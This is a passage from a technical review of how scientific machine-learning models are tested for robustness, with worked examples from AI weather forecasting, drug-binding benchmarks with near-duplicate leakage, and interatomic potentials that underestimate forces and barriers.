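Ordinary noise rarely comes near the worst case. With a million equally weighted inputs, random errors typically have a thousandth of the effect of worst-case errors. Zhang and colleagues accept that most real inputs never contain the exact worst-case pattern. They add that random noise is more likely to come close to that pattern when a model has few inputs, as with the plasma model, which takes a single temperature as input.

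Real sensor faults need not be random. A badly calibrated satellite can shift thousands of values in the same direction, and even a small overlap with the pattern of errors that most harms the prediction can matter. If 51% of a million equal errors push the prediction one way and 49% the other, their combined effect is 2% of the worst case, in which all of them push the same way. This is 20 times the typical effect of random noise. Someone who tampers with the data can choose the most harmful pattern.

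The appropriate test therefore depends on the fault. Adding random noise gives a realistic figure for independent noise in each sensor, and a worst-case test gives one for tampering. To simulate a satellite's calibration error, a researcher could add a constant to all its readings. None of the weather experiments described here did this, and Imgrund and colleagues ruled it out by requiring their changes to average zero for each variable.

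### Training with added noise

A common way to make a model steadier is to add random noise to its training inputs but not to the correct answers. The model then learns to give nearly the right answer for slightly wrong inputs. This is especially useful in a rollout, where the model's own errors make every later input slightly wrong. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) reports that these errors appear in a weather model after a single one-hour step. The predicted weather maps looked realistic even to experts, but the network's internal representation of them was clearly separate from that of real weather.

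Adding noise to the training inputs can keep a model from amplifying small errors. Suppose a model predicts the temperatures of two points on a metal plate, and the two were always equal in the training data. The data then do not determine how the model should treat a difference between them. If the model multiplies any difference by 1.5 at each step, an error of 0.001 degrees grows to 3.3 degrees after 20 steps. When the developer adds separate noise to each input but keeps the two target temperatures equal, the best fit removes any difference at the next step, so the error cannot grow.

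This has a cost in accuracy. When a noisy input is above average, part of the excess is probably noise, so the best fit moves the prediction towards the average. Let s be the typical spread of the plate's real temperature and σ the typical noise in the mean of the two inputs. For a linear model, the best fit multiplies every departure from the average temperature by

s²/(s² + σ²).

If σ is a tenth of s, each step loses about 1% of the departure, so a plate that should keep its temperature loses 39% of the departure over 50 steps. With σ at a hundredth of s, the loss over the same 50 steps is only 0.5%. Developers therefore want noise about as large as the model's own errors and no larger. With many inputs, a network can reduce the loss by comparing neighbouring readings to separate noise from signal.

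Random noise also imitates a model's own errors imperfectly, because those errors tend to have a pattern. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* therefore proposes fine-tuning a weather model on its own outputs. Developers can train a model on worst-case errors to protect it against tampering. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to take too much computation for large weather models, or to make them less accurate, but they didn't test it.

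### When small differences should matter

Models usually score well on noise tests if their predictions hardly change, but sometimes the prediction should change. For example, at a compression of 0.05 m, pressing the spring one millimetre further raises the true force by about 0.175 N, but the fitted line's prediction rises by only 0.115 N.

The atmosphere is an extreme case because it is chaotic. If two detailed conventional simulations start from states that differ only slightly, their cloud patterns differ within 6 to 12 hours. The difference then spreads to larger scales until, after about two weeks, even their largest weather patterns have nothing in common. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, in which smaller differences grow faster at first, so reducing the starting error adds less and less forecasting time.

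*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. Taken at face value, its behaviour implied that the weather can be predicted indefinitely far ahead. Developers have since built larger models with other designs. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) tested Pangu-Weather again, together with Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast. Selz and Craig started each model from five states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in weather data.

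None of the six models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, small initial differences did not grow rapidly early on. In others, they grew quickly, but only because of numerical noise, and for some models the result depended on the type of processor. A test that measured only the speed of growth would have wrongly passed the second group.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that each produce many forecasts from the same starting weather. At scales of thousands of kilometres, the forecasts spread apart at a realistic rate. At about 400 km, three of the models began with as much spread as the conventional system, whose spread was already at its maximum, so there was no further growth to observe. The fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth of that spread and did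 not catch up. The evidence for missing growth at this scale therefore comes mainly from one model, and all the forecasts began on the same day in June 2021.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to training data that omit small and fast processes. They first used a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, and trained 12 identically designed networks on different parts of its data. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. Training on the complete data produced this growth but made forecasts of the slow variables about seven times worse. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average influence of the fast processes without learning how quickly they amplify errors.

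The researchers found the same trade-off in the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which differ in time step. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed error growth that resembled it, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may instead come from errors accumulating at each step, since this version needs 24 steps per day. It also produced more small-scale variation than real data contain, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that its error growth is the true butterfly effect.

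The missing effect matters little for everyday forecasts so far. According to the Eos magazine article *AI Meets Its Match*, errors in today's measurements are still large enough to make it comparatively negligible. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the effect would dominate only if those errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. The omission matters more for anyone who uses such a model to decide whether better instruments are worth buying, because the model would overstate how much further ahead those instruments would let forecasters predict.

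GenCast responds too weakly to ordinary tiny differences in its input, yet Imgrund and colleagues could make it forecast a hurricane by adding very small, deliberately chosen changes. Both can be true because a model can damp most small differences and still strongly amplify a few patterns. A test that only adds random noise and scores steady forecasts as good would miss both faults.

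## Audits of training data and of published tests

An auditor takes existing data or papers and checks whether the reported accuracy would hold up in a fairer test. The auditor might search a data set for near-copies, retrain a published model without them, or rerun the solver that a paper used for comparison. Auditors examine data and models that people use, but they rarely track the results of using a model. They can establish that a reported error is too low, but not how often it led to a bad decision.

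Such faults occur in many sciences. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) cites a count by Kapoor and Narayanan, who gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields that examined reproducibility problems in 294 papers. One common cause is leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training. The count doesn't measure the share of all papers that have such problems.

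### Near-copies in tests of drug binding

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug designers want to predict how strongly a molecule will bind. Developers typically train models for this on PDBbind, a database of 19,443 complexes (proteins with a small molecule attached), and test them on a benchmark called CASF. None of the test complexes is in the training data, but *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* notes that all the test proteins and a third of the test small molecules appear there in other complexes.

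Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every test complex with every training complex. They found nearly 600 pairs in which the proteins had similar shapes, the molecules were chemically similar and sat in a similar position, and the pK values differed by at most 1. These pairs involved 49% of the test complexes.

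The researchers tested how accurate copying alone would be by predicting each test complex's pK as the average of the values for the five most similar training complexes. This look-up was about as accurate as some published neural networks. They then removed the near-copies and the most repetitive training examples, about 12% of the training data in all, and retrained several models. The table gives the root-mean-square error in pK units on the 285 complexes of the 2016 benchmark.

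| Method | Full training data | Cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up of five similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy, a network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, the researchers' own network | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without any protein data | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy's typical error in binding strength grew from a factor of 11 to a factor of 30. GenScore, a newer network, lost much less accuracy and ended at 1.362.

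Another result suggests that having less training data is not the main cause of the losses, though it could explain part of them. On the 144 test complexes with no near-copy in the full training data, GEMS had an error of 1.483 after training on the full data and 1.367 after training on the cleaned data. By calculation from these averages, its error on the other 141 complexes rose from about 0.88 with the full data to about 1.24 with the cleaned data. With the near-copies removed from training, the two groups were almost equally hard for GEMS.

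The cleaned test may still exaggerate the problem slightly. The filter kept training complexes that closely resembled a test complex if the two pK values differed by more than 1. A model that copies pK values from similar training complexes will therefore sometimes copy a wrong one, whereas a truly new complex would have no close match to copy from.

GEMS's small lead over GenScore is also uncertain. GEMS did much worse at first on the cleaned data, and Graber and colleagues improved its design before reporting 1.308. If benchmark results guided those improvements, the benchmark was no longer an independent test of GEMS. GEMS's error also rises when they delete the protein, which shows that it uses the protein data but doesn't establish their claim that it understands how proteins and molecules interact.

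They wanted to retrain other leading models too, but for most of them the code, training instructions or data were unavailable. We therefore don't know how far leakage inflated those models' scores.

Even a careful developer can cause this kind of leakage by splitting data at random. Suppose a data set contains pairs of near-copies and a developer holds out a random tenth for testing. For each held-out member of a pair, there is a 90% chance that the other member is in the training data. For groups of three, the chance that at least one of the other two is there is 99%. Nearly half of the training complexes in PDBbind belong to groups of near-copies, so if a random tenth of all the training complexes were held out, roughly 45% of that tenth would have a near-copy in the remaining training data.

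### Training data gathered near equilibrium

Near-copies of training examples make a test too easy. Data can also cover only some of the cases a model will be used on, as happened with learned interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. They replace density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical calculation.

Energy can be pictured as a landscape where stable arrangements of atoms lie at the bottoms of valleys, and an atom moving from one site to another has to cross a pass. Much of the public training data comes from calculations that move atoms from a plausible starting arrangement into the nearest valley. Most examples therefore lie near the bottom, where forces are small.

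*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested three potentials designed for most of the periodic table, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on higher-energy atomic arrangements. All three predicted an energy landscape that was too flat, which the researchers call softening. The predicted energies of surfaces and defects were too low, and so was the highest vibration frequency in over 90% of 229 materials.

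The potentials also usually underestimated energy barriers. For 470 routes of magnesium ions through crystals, the average error in the barrier was between 0.30 and 0.49 electronvolts (eV), depending on the potential. Because the hopping rate depends exponentially on the barrier, an underestimate of 0.30 eV at room temperature makes an ion appear to hop about 100,000 times too often. A poor battery material could therefore look like an excellent one.

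Because these errors mostly point the same way, a simple correction removes part of them. Force is the slope of the energy landscape, so multiplying the predicted energy E by a number c multiplies every force f by c too:

E_corrected = cE, and f_corrected = cf.

For one lithium compound, CHGNet's forces in high-energy states were on average about 0.86 times the DFT forces (the slope of a line fitted through them). Deng and colleagues fitted c to a single extra DFT calculation, which removed most of this softening and raised the slope to 0.97. But the average force error fell by only 13%, from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström. Retraining the whole network on ten calculations reduced the error to 0.125.

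Both corrections were tested only on other arrangements of the same compound, so a user may need new calculations for each material. The preprint's abstract calls one extra data point an effective remedy. The abstract of the published version, *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, omits this claim and says only that much of the error is systematic and can be corrected efficiently.

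The more computationally demanding remedy is to broaden the training data. Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2024), in *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, calculated 118 million structures, many of them deliberately distorted or heated. They report that potentials trained on these data show little or no softening.

Later measurements suggest that the data are only part of the cause. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) compares two types of potential in several sizes. The table shows the average force they predict in high-energy states as a percentage of the DFT force.

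| Potential | 1.6 million older structures | 113 million structures, including OMat24 |
|---|---|---|
| NequIP, small | – | 86.1% |
| NequIP, medium | – | 95.0% |
| NequIP, large | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Allegro, large | 92.8% | 96.9% |

The small NequIP had about 70 times as much training data as the large one in the first column, yet it was much softer. A network apparently also needs enough capacity to fit the steep parts of the energy landscape. Deng and colleagues had already noticed less softening in larger models, but they did not test the effect of size separately.

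For batteries, broader training data clearly helped some models. *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (Guo, Gui and Wang, 2026) tested potentials on 44 routes taken by lithium and sodium ions. As the training data became broader, the error of one version of MACE fell from 0.312 to 0.148 and then to 0.089 eV. Even an error of 0.089 eV can change the predicted hopping rate by a factor of about 30 at room temperature. In the Orb family, a new network design reduced the error from 0.348 eV to between 0.075 and 0.111 eV with the same training data. Adding OMat24 to the new design's training data then brought little or no gain.

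When Guo and colleagues calculated from simulated ion motion how strongly each material's conduction depends on temperature, all the potentials had poor or negative R² scores. A negative score means that predicting the average for every material would have been more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the potentials therefore could not rank the materials correctly. Screening requires correct ranking, so this result is evidence against their conclusion that the best potentials are ready for screening large numbers of battery materials.

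### Errors in the reference values

Deng and colleagues measured errors against DFT, which is itself an approximation. For some metals, researchers add a term called the Hubbard U correction. In the large public data sets, they apply it to oxides and fluorides of eight metals, including iron and manganese, but not to other compounds of those metals. A potential trained on these data has to fit energies calculated in two different ways.

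The damage shows up in the errors by element reported in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*. For compounds of vanadium, chromium, manganese and iron, the average energy error was 27 to 48 thousandths of an eV (meV) per atom, compared with 19.7 meV for all compounds. The paper attributes this to the inconsistent correction and to the complicated bonding of these metals, but the data don't separate the two causes. Increasing the training data from 10.5 to 113 million structures hardly improved these energy predictions. The new structures followed the same correction rules and contained no new chemistry.

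A consistent error can be harder to notice than an inconsistent one. Barroso-Luque and colleagues started every calculation with the atoms' magnetic moments pointing the same way, although in some materials an alternating pattern has lower energy. They compared 423 compounds with the Materials Project, an older database that sometimes starts from the lower-energy pattern. The energies differed by 13.5 meV per atom on average, and by more than 50 meV for some magnetic compounds. The average difference between these two reasonable methods was almost as large as the reported error of their best potential, which was 18 meV per atom on a benchmark of new materials.

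### Random, family, time and source splits

A short calculation shows why a random held-out test misses a bias that all the data share. Let f(x) be the true answer for an input x, b(x) the error in the recorded answer, and g(x) the model's prediction. The test measures the average of

(g − f − b)²

over the training distribution. The user needs to know the average of (g − f)² over the cases met in use. If the model reproduces the recorded answers perfectly, then g = f + b. The test reports an error of zero, while the true squared error is the average of b². This is what happened with the miscalibrated load cell. A larger test set of the same kind doesn't help, because b cancels out in every example.

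When sampling is one-sided, a random test can greatly understate a model's error in use. Suppose 0.1% of a potential's data lie high on the slopes of the energy surface, where its error is ten times its error near the valley bottom. The root-mean-square error on a random sample of those data is only 5% higher than the error near the bottom. If half of the cases in use lie high on the slopes, the root-mean-square error in use is about seven times the error near the bottom.

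Developers can learn more by choosing what to hold out.

| Test data | Faults the test can expose | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Memorising individual examples | Near-copies, gaps in the data, shared errors |
| Whole families | Dependence on near-copies | Errors common to all families |
| Recent examples | Changes in what people study or how they measure it | Near-copies of older cases, errors in unchanged methods |
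| Examples from another source | Errors and habits of one laboratory or program | Errors that all sources share |

*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) used two of these methods. It divided PDBbind so that similar proteins and molecules did not appear in both the training and test data, and it built a separate test from complexes deposited since 2020. A recent complex may still involve a protein from the training data, so a split by time alone doesn't prevent leakage. Models usually score lower when the data are split by family. According to *GRIPHIN*, a paper on a later binding model, Francoeur and colleagues saw accuracy drop when they kept each cluster of similar complexes on one side of the split.

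OMat24 has a random test set and three others, made up of unseen compositions, unseen combinations of elements and unseen structure types. Errors were highest on the unseen structure types. All four sets use the same magnetic starting point, so testing on them cannot reveal the error it causes. Barroso-Luque and colleagues could detect that error only by comparing their values with those from another source.

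### A validation record for every training example

To split data by source, or to find every example with a particular correction, a developer has to know how each example was made. Wilke (2026), in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning*, proposes storing this information with every simulated example. Each one would contain:

- the original observation, such as a photograph or scan
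- the complete simulation model built from it
- outside influences such as lighting, temperature and calibration
- the solver's full result and the quantity to be predicted
- a verification and validation record.

Verification checks whether the solver solved the equations correctly, and validation checks whether those equations were right for the case. The record would state, for example, whether a finer mesh changed the answer, how far the answer was from a physical measurement, and whether an expert approved it. An auditor could also change one parameter, rerun the stored simulation and compare a learned model's prediction with the new answer.

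For interatomic potentials, such records would make the Hubbard U problem easier to handle, because developers could label the two kinds of calculation and train the network to treat them separately. The records alone would not prevent softening. Every example near an energy minimum can have a flawless record, and the lack of examples elsewhere only becomes visible when someone examines the whole dataset.

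Wilke wants a qualified expert to approve each example at first. At one minute each, approving the 118 million structures in OMat24 would take more than 220 years of uninterrupted work. Wilke expects automated checks to do much of this work eventually, but only human approval has been demonstrated in the existing system. Wilke also warns that the system's uncertainty ranges are its own estimates until someone compares them with measurements, and that solver errors can dominate in problems such as turbulence and fracture. The paper contains no new data, so whether models trained on such examples are more reliable is still untested.

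### Weak baselines and selective reporting

Errors in data affect a model's accuracy, but users also need to know whether the model is worth using instead of a conventional solver. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed papers, available by April 2023, that compare the speed of learned models and conventional solvers on equations related to fluid flow. They checked whether each paper compared the two at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the solver was efficient for that equation.

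A fair speed comparison between a surrogate and a solver requires equal accuracy. In many two-dimensional solvers, doubling the cell width cuts the work by a factor of eight, because there are a quarter as many cells and half as many time steps. Going from a 64 by 64 grid to a 16 by 16 grid therefore cuts it by a factor of 64. If a surrogate is 50 times as fast as the solver on the fine grid but only as accurate as the solver on the coarse grid, then the solver is faster than the surrogate at that accuracy.

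Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a conventional solver, 60 (79%) failed at least one of the two requirements. McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten results with stronger solvers, and in seven of them the solver beat the learned model. In the most cited paper, a speed-up of about 1,000 shrank to 7. In another, a model reported to be 12 times faster was 35 to 500 times slower. For these reruns, McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

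This matters for robustness because a coarse solver is not trained on data, so its inputs cannot fall outside a training distribution. An engineer can also refine the solver's grid and see how much the answer changes. If the solver is as fast and as accurate as the surrogate, an engineer has little reason to accept the surrogate's narrower limits.

McGreivy and Hakim also suspect that researchers often leave out unfavourable results. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

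McGreivy and Hakim also compared their 76 papers with 60 on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than solvers at this task. Speed relative to solvers appeared in 80% of the abstracts in the first group and 8% in the second. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 76 papers were included only if they compared speed somewhere, and the 60 did not have to meet that condition. Only seven of the 60 mentioned relative speed, and five of those seven did so in the abstract, which is not far from 80%. Some of the others may have had a different aim. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

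### Robustness tests of biomedical models

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined over 50 large pretrained models for medicine and biology, including many that process text or images. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of the models. Developers may have run tests that they did not publish, so this figure measures the available evidence, not the models' quality.

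| Published evidence of robustness | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Similar performance on several data sets | 33.3% |
| Test on data from an external site | 9.8% |
| Test on deliberately shifted data | 5.9% |
| Test on synthetic data | 3.9% |

The most common kind of evidence is also weak, because researchers usually don't know how the data sets are related. Several of them may contain near-copies of the training data, as CASF did with PDBbind. Data from an external site can test a model on a different source, but only about five models (9.8%) had such a test.

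Xian and colleagues propose that developers list in advance the situations that matter for each task and test the model in them. For a program that drafts reports on magnetic resonance images, their example list includes images from the four largest scanner manufacturers, common imaging faults, and images that don't show human anatomy, which the program may refuse to process.

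## Weather models tested on withheld storms, record events and daily forecasts

Weather archives go back decades, so researchers can leave chosen storms out of a model's training data and test the model on similar ones. Forecasters can also compare each day's forecast with what happened a few days later. Few other fields offer both kinds of evidence for the same type of model.

### How a weather model learns from ERA5

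Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Observations leave large gaps, especially over the oceans. ECMWF fills them by making a short forecast with a physical model, then adjusting it to fit the measurements taken around that time. The result, called a reanalysis, gives a complete map of the atmosphere several times a day, on a grid with cells a quarter of a degree wide (about 28 km at the equator).

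FourCastNet describes the atmosphere with 20 variables. It was trained to predict an ERA5 map from the one six hours earlier, using about 54,000 such pairs from 1979 to 2015. A ten-day forecast is a rollout of 40 steps.

This procedure uses no equations of motion, so the model can learn physics only from ERA5. It also inherits ERA5's faults. For example, ERA5's 28 km wide cells blur the core of a tropical cyclone, so the strongest storms look weaker in the data than they were.

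### Strong storms left out of the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet could learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa), which is lower in stronger storms. They prepared five training sets from ERA5.

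| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | Every map with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Rand | A random 25% of the data, but no maps with strong tropical cyclones |
| noWP | Maps with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| noNA | Maps with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

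In ERA5, 988 hPa roughly marks the start of Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale, so noTC contains only the weaker tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, from different random starting weights. Training each network took about a week on four powerful graphics processors. They added random noise to the training inputs because some of the forecasts became unstable without it.

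The test storms were 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call them Category 5, but wind speed defines that category, and more than 20 storms reached it in those years. For each storm, they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states.

One of the 20 was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h within 24 hours in September 2023. The networks trained on Full and Rand forecast this strengthening about a day late, and the pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all of their forecasts. Every forecast from the noTC networks showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly regaining strength, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on the noTC forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output suggested that they were wrong.

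The other storms gave the same result. When the forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the noTC networks had some success on the first day, but then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the networks predicted it would weaken. A few noTC forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the rollout had become unstable and was about to break down.

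The Rand networks had just as little training data as the noTC networks but did about as well as the Full ones, so the failure must come from the missing storms rather than the smaller amount of data. A standard test would not have revealed it, because all three groups had similar errors for global weather, for weaker cyclones and even for the tracks of the strong ones. A cyclone's track depends largely on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

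### What carries over from other storms

The noTC networks' training data still included pressures below 988 hPa, from many deep storms outside the tropics, but not the wind patterns that accompany such pressures in strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour, while the other storms draw theirs from temperature contrasts between air masses. In the tropics, winds get markedly stronger as the pressure falls, whereas a deep storm further north can have low pressure and fairly light winds over large areas.

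Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The noWP and noNA networks, trained without strong storms from the western Pacific and the North Atlantic respectively, correctly predicted strengthening for every test storm in the ocean left out, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the noWP networks did about as well as the Full networks. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so a network could have learned to predict strong storms in only one region. The North Atlantic result is weaker evidence, because only about 9% of the strong storms in the data occurred there, compared with about 51% in the western Pacific, and the noNA networks kept nearly all the strong storms from elsewhere.

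Another possible explanation for the noTC failure is that the networks had not learned the physics of a cyclone. In a real one, away from the surface, the pull towards the low pressure at the centre nearly balances two outward effects of the rotating wind:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV.

Here g is gravity, V the wind speed, r the distance from the centre and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. At 20 degrees north and 50 km from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second requires a surface of constant pressure to rise by about 5.4 metres for every kilometre outward. A forecast that combined that slope with a wind of 40 metres per second would break the balance, because the slower wind requires a rise of only 3.5 metres per kilometre.

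The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. Forecasts from both the noTC and Full networks violated it to much the same extent within about 200 km of the centre. The Full networks still predicted the strong storms fairly well, so a lack of balance cannot by itself explain why the noTC networks failed, and forcing a model to satisfy the balance might not fix the failure.

Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share this limit, since developers train them in a similar way. They tested only FourCastNet, a model from 2022, because it needed little enough computing to train 25 times. They also tested only tropical cyclones, so a model may still be able to learn about extreme heat or cold from milder cases.

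### Records for heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, examined more models and more kinds of event, without retraining. They compared existing forecasts from three 2023 models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast.

A 2020 value counted as a record if it was hotter, colder or windier than any ERA5 value for the same land cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Outside Antarctica, which was excluded, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from a much smaller number of separate weather events, because a single heat wave can break the record in thousands of neighbouring cells.

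Across all 2020 weather, the AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times (the time between starting a forecast and the moment it describes). GraphCast and Fuxi also had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. For record events, however, HRES was more accurate than every AI model at almost all lead times, and the gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead or less.

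An AI model can have a lower average error than a physical model and still do worse on records, because records hardly affect the average. Only one in 1,100 of the roughly 179 million combinations of grid cell and time in the 2020 data is a heat record. Suppose an AI model has a typical error of 1.8 degrees on ordinary days and 4 degrees on record days, while a physical model has errors of 2 and 3 degrees. Over the whole year, their root-mean-square errors are 1.80 and 2.00 degrees. Training minimizes the same kind of average, so predicting records accurately does little to reduce the training error. The training data also contain no examples beyond the existing record for each place and month.

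The AI models' forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. A soft limit on the forecasts near the old record would produce this pattern. If a model's forecasts for a place stop at 40 °C, it is 1 degree too low at 41 °C and 3 degrees too low at 43 °C. For cold records, HRES's error stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. For heat and wind records, it tended to underestimate slightly, though much less than the AI models did. HRES calculates temperature from physical equations that don't refer to past records.

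Most of these records were only local. A temperature that breaks the record in Siberia may be ordinary in Spain, so the AI models' training data included plenty of examples of equally hot air, but apparently these did not help enough. Sun and colleagues likewise found that training on storms from another ocean only partly made up for the withheld storms.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts only on days when a record fell leaves out false alarms, so a forecaster who predicts record heat every day will look excellent. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. HRES could in principle have won because it predicts extremes too often.

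Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways. They found no sign in the errors over the whole year that any model was exaggerating. They also counted how many of the real records each model forecast and how many of its forecast records were real. When the models caught the same share of real records, HRES raised fewer false alarms than the AI models. They then selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping only those in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate, although far fewer cases remained. GraphCast had an advantage in this comparison because its developers had fine-tuned the operational version on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

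The dilemma also complicates the finding that AI models underestimate records. Suppose the available information makes 36 °C and 40 °C equally likely for the day after tomorrow. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict 38 °C. That forecast will be 2 degrees too low on the days that reach 40 °C, even though no other forecast has a lower expected squared error. Some of the underestimate may therefore come from averaging rather than a failure to extrapolate. Averaging probably does not explain most of it, because the gap between HRES and the AI models was widest at short lead times, when forecasts are least uncertain.

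They also report that the AI models' forecasts of records correlate with one another, and infer that the models tend to make mistakes on the same events. This conclusion is less secure, because correct forecasts also correlate, since they all match the same weather. Showing that the mistakes coincide would require comparing the missed records and false alarms directly. If they do coincide, consulting a second AI model is less likely to reveal the first one's mistakes.

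### New conditions that models handled well

GraphCast accurately predicted Dubai's record rainfall in April 2024, even though the event was unprecedented there. Zhang and colleagues, who cite this case, mention one possible explanation, that the storm resembled past extremes in other regions. That would fit the partial success of the noWP and noNA networks. However, this is a single event, and their own study doesn't show how typical it is. They left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable in some regions.

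Sun and colleagues cite a study by Rackow and colleagues, who found that AI models keep fairly robust skill in short forecasts when the climate has changed. This is good evidence that general warming does not make such models useless. It is consistent with the results on record events, because most days in a warmer climate are ordinary for that climate, and a model can forecast them well while underestimating the worst heat wave.

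These findings suggest that an unprecedented value is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a model will fail. It is more useful to check whether the training data contain a similar process of similar strength anywhere in the world, though a forecaster would find this harder than checking whether a temperature is above the local record.

### Daily forecasts at ECMWF

ECMWF put its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily operation on 25 February 2025. A version that produces 51 possible forecasts at a time followed on 1 July. Both run alongside the physical Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which includes HRES. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS is more accurate than the IFS for most quantities, with errors typically 5–15% lower in the medium range. For rain, the improvement provides half a day to a day of extra warning.

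AIFS's lead over IFS does not depend on late observations, because both models start from the same analysis. This removes a doubt about many earlier comparisons, because researchers typically started AI models from ERA5 (Brocker, 2026). For each starting time used in the main comparison of record events, ERA5 draws on observations from up to nine hours later, which no forecaster has when a forecast is due. HRES uses observations from only up to three hours later. AIFS still depends on IFS, because ECMWF needs the physical system to produce the shared analysis.

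Daily operation also shows how a model's performance changes over time. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that AI models led IFS by about a third of a day in forecasting the large-scale flow of the atmosphere. They add that the gap tends to shrink unless developers retrain the models on more recent data. Pangu-Weather had once been ahead of IFS on this measure but was by then slightly behind. ECMWF's advisory committee also noted a small decrease in the skill of AIFS and similar models over the previous year. The gap narrowed partly because a major upgrade in November 2024 made IFS more accurate.

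Results for moderately extreme temperatures depend on the terrain. Gascón (2026) compared forecasts with European weather station readings in *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes*. On flat land, AIFS predicted extreme cold better than IFS, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. The table shows the average error of winter forecasts made three days ahead at three example stations.

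| Station | AIFS | IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Flat land | 1.3 °C too warm | 0.6 °C too cold |
| Valley | 5.0 °C too warm | 1.9 °C too warm |
| Mountain top | 1.4 °C too cold | 4.6 °C too cold |

On still winter nights, cold air collects in valleys, and AIFS missed this completely at the example station. AIFS uses a 31 km grid and IFS a 9 km grid, but a finer grid does not fully solve the problem. A version of IFS with a 4.4 km grid was slightly less accurate in valleys than the standard version because its forecasts there were slightly warmer.

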